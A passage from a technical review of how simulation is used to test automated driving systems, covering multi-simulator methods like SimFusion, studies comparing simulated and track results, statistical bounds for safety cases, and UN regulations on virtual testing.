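The classifier may contribute less to this gain than the paper suggests. SimFusion's advantage shrank to 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX when the comparison was with sending scenarios to the two simulators at random. If these are relative increases, random routing found about 36 failures per search with FrenetiX, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain would then come from adding a second, faster simulator, and a smaller part from the classifier's choice of when to use it.

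A testing method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters, and for the pedestrian scenario SimFusion found failures in 94% of the clusters, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly across the clusters, with an entropy (a measure of evenness) of 43% compared with 80%, so many of the extra failures were probably variants of a few kinds.

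SimFusion's searches used 3,085 detailed runs, 31% fewer than the 4,500 used by searches with the detailed simulator alone. The reduction is only 18% if we include the 592 detailed runs that supplied the classifier's training data, although later searches could reuse the classifier. The count also seems to leave out some of the runs that confirmed failures. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion produced 1,481 confirmed failures from a stated 1,447 detailed runs, which is possible only if the total omits at least 34 confirmation runs.

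The time saving is more convincing. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion took 44 seconds per confirmed failure, or 62 seconds when the time needed for the training data is spread over six searches. The detailed simulator alone took about 142 seconds.

The team also checked for failures that SimFusion had missed by taking a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and rerunning them in the detailed one. In the rerun, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. These rates are roughly what a 0.8 threshold allows, since it accepts up to a 20% chance of disagreement. About 1,000 of the pedestrian tests ran in the simple simulator. If most of them passed and the sample was representative, SimFusion missed around 200 pedestrian failures.

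That may be acceptable in a search for as many failures as possible in a limited time, but it would be a serious problem for a team that wanted to count the simple simulator's passes as evidence of safety.

### Weaknesses in the reference

SimFusion's figures take the detailed simulator's verdict as correct, and some features of the experiment make this doubtful.

One is the time step, which the team set to 0.15 seconds in CARLA after preliminary experiments. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 1.5 metres in one step, and the pedestrian test fails if the moving car comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian, so the closest moment can fall between two steps. The step is also longer than the 0.1-second limit in the older CARLA documentation described earlier. If the same limit on physics substeps applied here, the physics covered only about two-thirds of each step. CARLA's timing was therefore coarse,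 even though its lidar and vehicle models may well be more detailed than the simple simulator's.

A FrenetiX run fails if the car comes within 0.5 metres of another vehicle or ends more than 2 metres from its goal area. A car in BeamNG that accelerates a little more slowly than planned could therefore end the run too far from its goal area and fail without endangering anyone. Some of the "missed failures" in CommonRoad may be of this kind, but the published totals don't separate them.

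CARLA's results can also vary between runs. The team reran scenarios with inconsistent results and saw little flakiness in preliminary experiments. An intermittent failure could still be mistaken for a difference between simulators.

No road or track test confirmed any of the failures, although both driving systems have a real vehicle. Even a few dozen tests with a dummy pedestrian would show whether CARLA's extra failures are worth finding, if the tests were split between scenarios that failed only in CARLA and scenarios that passed in both simulators.

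An earlier comparison is also limited by using a simulation as its reference. Malayjerdi, Kaljavesi and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-based Validation for Autonomous Vehicles with Different Fidelity Levels*, ran 15,000 simulations of a self-driving shuttle. The simple simulations missed problems that led to errors in more realistic ones, and improvements made in the simple simulator carried over poorly. This shows that the choice of simulator matters to developers.

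### Whether more detail brings results closer to the real car

The most direct evidence comes from *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026), which compares simulated laps with a real lap that an automated racing car drove at Monza, at up to 267 km/h. The full vehicle model has 14 degrees of freedom and includes the suspension, tyres, aerodynamics and delays in the controls. The researchers simplified one part at a time and simulated the lap 30 times with each version, using the real car's control software.

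The table compares how far the car strayed from its planned path. The second column gives the average difference from the real car's largest error. The third shows how poorly the errors matched over the whole lap, relative to the full model.

| Vehicle model | Difference in largest error | Mismatch over the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | About 0.1 m | Baseline |
| No weight transfer between the wheels | About 0.2 m | 9% lower |
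| Left and right wheels merged (single-track) | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Simpler tyre formula | 0.3 to 0.4 m | Over 75% higher |
| Linear tyres | 0.3 to 0.4 m | About three times as high |

Modelling the tyres in detail clearly helped. Modelling weight transfer helped less, since leaving it out made the largest error worse but slightly improved the match over the lap. Leaving out control delays hardly changed the largest error, but it affected the car's path even in gentle driving.

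Sagmeister and colleagues found that, near the limit of the car's grip, reducing tyre grip by 10% changed the results over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications did. Two equally detailed simulators with slightly different tyre values could therefore disagree more than a detailed simulator and a simple one. They conclude that getting the parameters right is probably more important than modelling every effect.

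The comparison somewhat favours the full model. The team didn't have all of the car's tyre and suspension data, so it adjusted the full model until it matched the recorded driving. It did not readjust the simplified versions, and some of them might have matched the recording more closely if it had. The real data also come from a single lap, by a very stiff car driven much harder than any road car.

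Nearly all the versions, including the full model, predicted smaller errors than the real car made. If the test had set a limit on the error, the real car could have failed where the most detailed simulation passed. Testers who use such a simulator as their reference would not discover this by comparing it with the simpler models, because most of those predicted even smaller errors.

Some evidence suggests that a detailed simulator can follow reality closely in ordinary road driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with the same scenes in a neural reconstruction simulator, for 138 episodes at intersections and 75 on curvy roads. The distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre both had a correlation above 0.9 between simulation and reality.

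But values can correlate without being equal. If the simulator made every gap 1 metre too large, the correlation would still be perfect, but the car could pass scenarios in simulation that it failed in reality. The study also covered average performance rather than rare failures, and it did not include a simpler simulator, which might have done just as well. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real errors in following speed commands.

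More detail can be a disadvantage when robots learn in simulation. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained navigation systems for three robots and found that adding fidelity did not help the systems learn. The detailed simulation was slow, which limited training, and the systems adapted to inaccuracies in its physics. Testing a finished driving system is a different task, but a search for failures can exploit the same kind of inaccuracy. SimFusion would count the resulting failures as confirmed, because it checks them only in the simulator that produced them.

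## The case for checking each simulator against the real vehicle

A second simulator, or a more detailed one, is still a model. Some researchers therefore argue that neither agreement between simulators nor added detail shows that a result holds on the road, and that each simulator needs its own comparison with physical runs. The comparison also has to suit the claim it supports. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that finding failures, comparing versions of a driving system, deciding pass or fail and estimating risk on the road all need different evidence. For example, if every car in a simulator stops 2 metres too late, the simulator might still rank two braking systems correctly, but some safe cars would fail the test.

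Comparing a simulator with a real vehicle can expose errors that the simulator's data alone would not reveal. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated vehicle with a real one in a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. Neither set of data looked wrong on its own, but the simulated vehicle's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real vehicle's, and its peak roll was only about a tenth as large.

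### Simulated pedestrian tests repeated on a track

The most direct evidence on whether simulated passes and failures hold for a full-size car is several years old. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to choose track tests for a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system. Their version of Apollo dates from January 2019, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, but few later studies have compared simulator and track results in this way.

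In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates partway and then walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. It ran 1,294 versions in a simulated copy of the test track. About 2% of the runs were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

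The team then chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Three had passed but had settings close to those of unsafe cases ("borderline" in the table). The other two had passed, as had all the cases with similar settings.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
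| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%), including one collision. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). The paper reports these as percentages of test cases, but they are percentages of runs. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 24% to 91% and 68% to nearly 100%), and accounting for repeated runs of the same case would make them wider.

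Even if 93.3% of simulated passes are safe on the track, the rest could include more unsafe runs than the simulated failures do, because passes are so common. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,270 simulated passes were unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 unsafe runs, compared with about 16 from the 26 simulated failures. The real number of unsafe passes is probably much lower, since the team took most of its passing cases from near the unsafe ones, and the only unsafe one was a borderline case. But only five track runs tested cases well away from any failure.

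Among the passing cases, the simulated distance predicted the track results poorly. The third borderline case had a larger simulated distance than the first safe case, yet the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy in one track run. Its settings were close to those of failing cases, which was a better sign of the risk.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to find out why the car had failed. Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first, and in the fifth it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. The team did not publish a similar diagnosis of the simulated failures, so some tests that failed both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons.

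### Opposite errors in one small-car simulator

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) covers many more tests but uses the small Donkey Car and its simulated twin. The real and simulated cars had similar steering angles, a finding the digital siblings study relied on, but their positions on the track differed significantly for all three networks.

The researchers then degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and low contrast, at five strengths. Each network drove one lap per condition in each environment. The totals were close, with 197 failures in 285 simulated laps and 206 in 285 physical ones, but results for the same network and condition often differed. The researchers scored each failure by where it happened and whether the car recovered. The simulated and physical scores were the same in 58% of pairs, while the physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car did worse in 15%. In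 a follow-up analysis, 25 (29%) of 86 tests that had passed in simulation had failed on the physical car.

Adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead a particular network, gave the opposite pattern. The simulated car did worse than the physical one in 16 of 36 such pairs and never did better. One network failed 8 of its 12 simulated tests and none of its physical ones. The same simulator therefore overestimated performance on degraded images and underestimated it on adversarial ones, so a team that had checked it for only one kind of test would have been wrong to trust it for the other.

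The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers trained a separate network for each environment, so some of the differences may come from the networks. With one lap per condition, some may also be due to chance. The physical car could not record its position on the track, so another network had to estimate it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the track's width.

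### Measuring the distance between two paths

Verdicts hide how closely two runs match, so researchers also compare the paths. A common measure is the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both of them get from start to finish:

F(A, B) = min over α, β of ( max over t of |A(α(t)) − B(β(t))| ).

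Here A and B are the paths, t runs from 0 to 1, and α and β describe how the person and the dog pace themselves.

The Fréchet distance ignores timing because the points it compares can move along their paths at different speeds. Two cars that follow exactly the same line through a junction have a Fréchet distance of zero, even if one arrives a second later and hits a pedestrian the other missed.

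Fremont and colleagues used two other measures. Dynamic time warping also stretches time to line up the paths, but gives the average gap instead of the largest one. The Skorokhod distance is the worst deviation in either space or time, so a 1-metre gap at one point gives a distance of 1, and so does a 1-second delay throughout.

The team used these measures to see how much of the mismatch came from the simulator. On the track, a person had started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so it did not always move at the planned moment. For four track runs with accurate position data, the team entered the actual timings into the simulator and ran each test five times.

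| Measure | Between track and simulation | Between repeated simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (dynamic time warping) | 0.90 to 1.39 m | 0.17 to 0.37 m |
| Worst deviation (Skorokhod, metres or seconds) | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |

The average gap between track and simulation was 3.5 to 6.4 times the gap between repeated simulations, so variation between simulation runs cannot explain most of it. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start driving from the real car's starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. Sparser lidar data and the different computers running Apollo may also have contributed, but the team did not test the causes separately.

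A simulated pass is certain to hold in reality if its safety margin is larger than the upper bound on the Skorokhod distance between the simulated and real runs. The five passing cases cleared the 2.5-metre limit by 1.55 to 3.45 metres, but the measured deviations were all above 5, so none of those passes could guarantee a pass on the track.

### Rebuilding a real drive in simulation

The alternative is to start from a real drive, rebuild it in simulation and run the same driving software again. This is known as a paired scenario. *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (Wagner, Groh and colleagues, 2019) argues for starting with the real drive because a track team can't reproduce a simulated scenario precisely. It also argues that a team can't validate a simulator as a whole and can only verify it locally, for scenarios close to a drive it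 has recorded.

A simulation that uses the other vehicles' true positions can give a different result from the original drive, because the driving software gets better information than it had on the road. In one of Wagner and colleagues' tests, another car cut in and braked in front of a car travelling at 100 km/h. The tested car's sensors placed the other car about 1.4 metres further away than it was. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that error adds 0.28 seconds to the estimated time to collision. Wagner and colleagues therefore recommend sensor models that reproduce the errors recorded in that particular scenario.

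Engineers at Volvo Cars combined the two directions. In *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) designed scenarios in simulation, ran each one five times on a test track, and then adjusted the simulation to fit the track data. They report three scenarios: a stationary obstacle, a car cutting in, and a car ahead changing lanes to reveal a stationary one. For each, they calculated the correlation between the simulated and real signals, and a relative error: the root-mean-square difference between the signals divided by the root-mean-square value of the real one.

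Most correlations were above 0.9. The relative error was 2% to 9% for speed, but 5% to 44% for the distance to the other vehicle and 15% to 37% for braking and acceleration. On the engineers' scale, an error below 10% is excellent and one above 30% is poor. In the scenario with the revealed car, the distance error ranged from 8% to 44% depending on which track run they compared with the simulation, so a team with only one track run could have rated the same simulator as excellent or poor.

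The adjustments also limit the conclusions. The engineers set the range of the simulated sensor to match the distance at which the real car had detected the obstacle. This allows a fair comparison of planning and braking, but it cannot show whether the simulator would have predicted a late detection, which made the modular system fail in the 2025 small-car study. The engineers also did not compare pass/fail verdicts.

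A simulator can match real data better at one stage of the driving software and worse at another. When Manivasagam and colleagues mixed ready-made 3D vehicle models with models reconstructed from recordings in their lidar simulation, object detection matched the real data less well, but the planned paths matched it better. A team that chose its simulator by detection alone would have rejected the version with the more realistic plans.

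A close match for one driving system doesn't show that a simulator ranks several systems correctly, either. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* makes this point about correlations between recorded signals and describes an alternative by Kadian and colleagues, who correlated the simulated and real performance of several navigation methods and reached a correlation of 0.844 after tuning the simulator. This kind of comparison is more relevant than a matching speed curve to a developer choosing between two software versions.

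### A full-size car on a Munich street

*Cam2Sim* (2026) does compare verdicts for a full-size car, in a small experiment. A DAVE-2 network used camera images to steer a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street at 20 km/h. The researchers rebuilt the street in CARLA and let the network drive there using either CARLA's own graphics or images produced by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs of colour fitted to recorded images.

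| Result | Real car | CARLA's images | Reconstructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 20% to 23% | 100% |
| Fréchet distance from the real path | Reference | Not given | 2.22 m |
| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | Not given | 67% |

Only the images differed between the two simulations, so they probably explain the change of verdict. With the reconstructed images, the simulated car got the same verdict as the real car but took a different path. If the test had failed any car that left the corridor, the real car would have passed and the simulated one would have failed. The published results do not show how far the three real runs differed from each other, so some of the 2.22 metres may be ordinary variation.

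With three runs of each kind, a difference of 3 failures to 0 gives p = 0.10. The simulated street had parked cars but no moving traffic, and the reconstruction used images recorded on the same street, so the result does not show how well the method would work for a situation that no car has recorded.

Other recent work with full-size cars does not provide paired verdicts. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports thorough simulated tests of Autoware and track tests of a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ. The track tests showed that the assessment procedure works with real vehicles, but the simulated and track tests used different driving systems. Sim2Val paired real drives with simulated ones but compared average measures of driving rather than verdicts.

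### What 235 studies measured

Such gaps are common. In the October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 222 of 235 studies (94%) report some validation or measurement, and 132 compare simulation directly with reality. But only 61 combine different kinds of measure, such as vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Nine use at least three of the four kinds, and three of those use all four. Safety outcomes are included in 34 studies, but only eight report a pass rate or a disengagement rate. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or a person takes it.

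A study can measure two things without showing that one caused the other. For example, it might find that the simulated images look unrealistic and that the simulated car drifts in its lane, when the drift actually comes from a poor tyre model. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a chain in which a discrepancy may change the car's behaviour, which may change the verdict. Each link needs its own evidence, because better images can leave the behaviour unchanged and a small delay can change the verdict, as in the earlier braking example. The 2025 small-car study obtained some of this evidence by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles and repeating the test. The review did not record how many studies established such links.

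Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired runs that report all four combinations of simulated and physical verdicts. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, 5 runs were unsafe in both simulation and reality, 3 were unsafe only in simulation, 1 was unsafe only on the track, and 14 were safe in both. The verdicts agreed in 19 of 23 runs (83%), and the simulator missed one of the six real failures. Both figures depend on how many simulated passes and failures the team chose to test on the track. If the team had tested more of the simulated passes, the share of real failures missed would probably have been higher.

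### The reply that physical tests are few, costly and variable

Eight people needed half a day to set up Fremont and colleagues' track test, and another half day to complete about 25 runs. According to *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), most practitioners still rely on closed-loop simulation before putting a system on real roads, because physical tests are expensive and complex.

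Track results also vary from run to run. In Fremont and colleagues' second borderline case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Fei and colleagues describe repeatability on the track as "far from perfect", partly because the other vehicle may not follow its planned path exactly. A single track run is therefore a weak reference, so physical tests need repeating as much as simulated ones do.

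Safety limits the conditions in which researchers can compare a simulator with the real vehicle. In the J-turn study, the researchers drove the real vehicle at only about 6 m/s, in conditions where the simulator predicted that the vehicle could complete the turn. This sensible precaution left the simulator unchecked in the conditions where a crash is most likely. A successful comparison can also go out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a retrained driving system or a new sensor model may require new physical measurements for some claims.

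These are good reasons to choose physical tests carefully, but they do not make a simulator more accurate. *Mind the Gap!* offers one way to choose. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty during its simulated lap and selected only the passes with above-median uncertainty for physical testing. This cut the number of physical tests from 86 to 42 and still caught 21 of the 25 failures. They set the threshold using the same simulated runs they then filtered, so it might work less well on new tests.

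### Is a failure in only one simulator an artefact?

MultiSim discards failures that occur in only one of its simulators, while SimFusion keeps failures that occur only in its detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues regard the failures SimFusion keeps as the more critical kind of disagreement. Sorokin and Stocco worked on both methods. The methods are meant for different pairs of simulators, but their rules can conflict. For example, MultiSim would discard a failure that occurs in BeamNG but not in a second simulator, while SimFusion would keep it.

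No published study seems to have used a full-size car to repeat a sample of the failures that occurred in only one of two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not establish that simulators match physical results when they agree with each other. The existing physical evidence is indirect.

Some evidence counts against discarding failures that occur in only one simulator. Fremont and colleagues used one simulator, and both of the unsafe cases they selected from it led to unsafe runs with the real car. If the car had passed those two cases in a second simulator, a rule requiring the simulators to agree would have discarded two real problems. In the 2025 small-car study, the modular system's failures were missing from the software tests but appeared in the mixed-reality and physical ones, so a failure that occurs only in the more realistic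 set-up can be real.

The Passat experiment comes closest to a direct test, because two versions of a simulation disagreed and a real car drove the same street. The failure that occurred in only one version was false, as MultiSim's rule would suggest. But that version had the less realistic images, so SimFusion's rule would also have rejected the failure. To find out which rule is more accurate, a team would need to use a real car to check failures that occur only in the more realistic simulator.

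A team could check simulators against the real vehicle by using a driving system that already has one, such as Autoware Mini and its Lexus. The team would run a large random set of scenarios several times in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then sort the scenarios into four groups. It would pick 30 scenarios at random from each group and run each one once with the real car on a track, in random order and with the same pass/fail rule.

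| Result in simulation | Track result if unshared failures are mostly artefacts | Track result if the detailed simulator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in both | Many failures | Many failures |
| Fails only in the detailed simulator | Few failures | Many failures |
| Fails only in the simple simulator | Few failures | Few failures |
| Passes in both | Few failures | Few failures |

Thirty scenarios per group would be enough to detect a large difference. Three failures in 30 give a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 27% for the real failure rate, and 19 in 30 give 44% to 80%. At Fremont and colleagues' pace, the 120 track runs would take about five days, including set-up.

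The team should also rerun both simulators with the timings recorded on the track, to check that their results still disagree when the test is the same. It should compare why the car failed as well as whether it failed. If the car left the road in simulation but hit the pedestrian on the track, the track test has not confirmed the simulated failure.

The experiment would reveal much less about failures that both simulators miss. Even if all 30 scenarios from the last group passed on the track, their real failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The results would also apply only to the driving system, pair of simulators and type of scenario tested. Until someone runs such an experiment, teams that save effort by discarding failures seen in only one simulator are taking an unmeasured risk.

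## What disagreement does to a safety case and how regulators respond

That risk reaches the public when a safety case uses simulation results. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on motorways", into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. The evidence that the car copes with vehicles cutting in might be 3,000 simulated cut-ins, 40 track runs and an analysis of what happens if the radar fails.

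Simulation can contribute to a safety case by finding failures for engineers to fix or by showing that failures are rare. A simulator that disagrees with others can still help find failures if someone checks the failures it reports. Disagreement is a bigger problem for a claim that failures are rare, because that claim relies on passed tests, which teams seldom investigate.

### How false alarms and missed failures do damage

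A false alarm makes the car look more dangerous than it is, so including false alarms in a failure rate makes the estimate conservative. But engineers spend time on a fault that doesn't exist, and their changes may make the real car worse, for instance by making it brake hard for harmless objects. A team that sees many false alarms may also get used to dismissing failures.

When a simulator misses a failure, the run counts as a pass, so there is no recorded failure to investigate. The pass then becomes evidence for a claim that the failure would have disproved.

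The two errors can also cancel out in the totals, as they largely did in the small-car laps of *Mind the Gap!*. A safety case that compared only total failures would have made that simulator look accurate.

### What 3,000 runs without a failure prove

Suppose a team draws 3,000 cut-ins at random from those the car will meet in service, and the car passes all of them in simulation. If the car's failure rate in the simulator is p, the chance of 3,000 passes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.1% that chance is about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is at most about 0.1%. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the simulated failure rate is roughly 3/n when n is large.

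The safety case needs the real failure rate, r. If the simulator shows only a share s of the real failures, the simulated failure rate is at least s × r, and therefore

r ≤ 0.1% / s.

If the simulator shows only a quarter of the real failures, the upper bound on the real failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet one such cut-in a week, that means up to four failures a week instead of one. The team would need 12,000 simulated runs without a failure to bring the bound back down to 0.1%.

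The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The scenarios are a random sample of what the car will meet. Scenarios from a search for failures are not, and neither are 3,000 small variations on ten recorded cut-ins.
- The driving software stays the same throughout. If engineers fix a failure halfway, they need a fresh sample, because the fix may work only for the scenarios that prompted it.
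- The pass/fail rule matches what the safety case means by a failure.
- The share s is correct for this driving system, this simulator and these scenarios.

Flaky tests don't invalidate the bound. One run of each scenario is enough if random events vary in the simulator as they do on the road, because the failure rate then includes failures that happen only some of the time. Using the same random seed for every run could remove some of that variation.

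### Why the missing share is rarely known

A team can measure s directly by collecting real failures, rerunning them in simulation and counting how many recur. If the simulator reproduces 10 of 40 real failures, the best estimate of s is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 41%. At the lower end of that interval, the bound on the real failure rate is 0.8%, twice the bound at the best estimate.

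Collecting the failures is harder. A car that fails 0.4% of real cut-ins would need about 10,000 physical runs to produce 40 failures. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues' track tests, about 25 runs in half a day, that would take 200 days. The team would then no longer need the simulator for this claim, because 40 failures in 10,000 runs would on their own put the real failure rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%.

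Teams can collect failures more easily by testing difficult scenarios, using an older version of the software, or adding faults on purpose. Each method changes the kind of failure they collect, so the measured share may not apply to the finished system.

In the physical comparisons described earlier, the share of real failures that also occurred in simulation ranged from five of six in Fremont and colleagues' track tests to none of seven in the 2025 small-car scenarios where simulation was too lenient. If simulation never reproduces a certain kind of failure, no number of simulated runs can establish an upper limit on how often that failure happens in reality.

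### What happens when a team explains failures away

In practice, 3,000 runs will seldom all pass. Suppose 12 fail, all of them in only one of the team's two simulators, and the team dismisses them as artefacts. It then reports no failures and an upper bound of 0.1% on the simulated failure rate. If all 12 count, the bound is 0.65%, so most of the apparent safety comes from dismissing them.

In the earlier worked example with two equally good simulators, 10% of the failures that appeared in only one were real. At that rate, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 12 is real. One real failure would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. Readers can't judge whether any of them are real unless the safety case lists each failure the team dismissed and the reason.

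Requiring both simulators to fail is a poor rule for counting passes, though it may be the best one for choosing track tests. In the same example, it detects only 64% of real failures, compared with 96% when a failure in either simulator counts. If 3,000 scenarios produce no failures under the chosen rule, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 0.16% when both simulators must fail and 0.10% when one is enough.

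A test is much harder to pass if a failure in either simulator counts than if the car must fail the same scenario in both. Under the looser rule, a car could fail hundreds of scenarios in each simulator and still have a clean record, as long as the two sets never overlapped. Even the stricter rule offers little protection if both simulators miss the same failures.

### What developers say about fidelity

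The testing experts who spoke to Song and colleagues thought that whether a simulator has enough fidelity depends on what is being tested. A simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Two of the experts said that conditions such as lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

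The share s can be high for one kind of failure and near zero for another. Suppose a car fails 0.1% of real cut-ins because it plans badly and 0.3% because its camera detects the other vehicle too late. A simulator that gives the planner perfect positions shows all the planning failures and none of the perception failures, so its overall share is a quarter. Applying that figure to both kinds of failure would be misleading. A safety case can instead use the simulated runs only for the claim about planning, and use recorded sensor data and physical tests for the claim about perception.

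Some of the experts want to move more tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. They would keep physical tests where hardware behaviour, communication delays or sensor effects are central to the claim. Those who discussed more realistic simulators, such as ones based on Gaussian splatting, said materials, reflections and deformation are still difficult to simulate.

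The interviews also show that the link between test results and a decision can be weak. Two experts said they rely partly on engineering experience when it is unclear whether they have tested enough. Two mentioned limits on time and equipment, which can force a team to accept known gaps. A system analyst described diagramming safety arguments in goal structuring notation, a standard way to link claims to evidence, but still found it hard to decide what "safe enough" means. The group reported no generally effective solution for safety arguments about learned driving systems, including how to justify the simulation's fidelity.

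These are the views of nine people, seven of whom the researchers reached through their own contacts. The views show that the problems exist in industry, but not how common they are.

### The case for simulating at scale

The strongest argument for large-scale simulation is that physical tests are too slow to demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing that a car fails at most 0.001% of cut-ins takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At 25 runs per half day, a track team would need more than 16 years. BeamNG took about three minutes per scenario in the MultiDrive experiments, so 100 computers could finish in about a week.

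Companies have also published evidence that their simulators resemble reality. The studies described earlier from Volvo Cars, the self-driving lorry company Waabi (on lidar) and the chip maker NVIDIA (*Sim2Val*) all found a close match on some measures, but none reports what share of real failures also occur in its simulator.

*Sim2Val* does offer a way to use a simulator that isn't exact. Its method, control variates, combines a few physical tests with many simulated ones:

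estimate = R + c (S_all − S_paired).

R is the average result of the physical tests, S_paired is the average when the simulator repeats the same tests, and S_all is the average over a much larger set of simulations. c sets how much weight the simulations get. If the simulator makes every gap 1 metre too large, the error appears in both S_all and S_paired and cancels out.

With the best value of c and a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with physical tests alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At ρ = 0.9 it falls to 19%, so 19 physical tests combined with the simulations give as precise an estimate as 100 physical tests alone. This method is a much stronger defence of simulation than the number of virtual miles, because it uses physical tests to correct the simulator's errors.

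The method saves far fewer physical tests when failures are rare. If the simulator raises no false alarms, ρ² between simulated and real verdicts roughly equals the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. A simulator that reproduces a quarter of them reduces the variance by only a quarter, so the team still needs 75 physical tests instead of 100. False alarms raise that number. The method therefore helps more with measures such as average distance than with the rare crashes that a safety case most needs to rule out.

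### The rules in force in December 2026

Regulators already accept simulation as evidence, but the main rules differ in legal status and detail. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations treaty record, it took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an amended version, covers speeds up to 130 km/h. It requires the approval authority to verify, through spot checks and tests, that the manufacturer's safety argument is strong enough.

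Simulation also helps define what counts as a failure under Regulation 157. The car must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation includes two models of driver performance to help decide which ones are preventable. In one, the modelled driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after identifying a risk and decelerates at up to 6 m/s². If this driver can't avoid a vehicle that cuts in, the collision counts as unpreventable. A small change in the simulated cut-in could therefore change both the car's behaviour and the standard it has to meet.

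The UN has also issued guidelines on a "new assessment/test method" (NATM), which combines virtual, track and road tests with audits and monitoring of cars in use. The guidelines are recommendations to regulators and do not bind manufacturers. *ADS* (2024), an entry on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines on safety into binding provisions on the credibility of virtual tests.

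Those provisions were meant for two new sets of rules. One is a UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Under the new rules, manufacturers' virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

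The other is a global technical regulation for countries in a separate UN agreement, including the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case and monitoring after sale. A proposal from 10 June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance for both sets of rules explains how to assess simulation credibility but adds no obligations.

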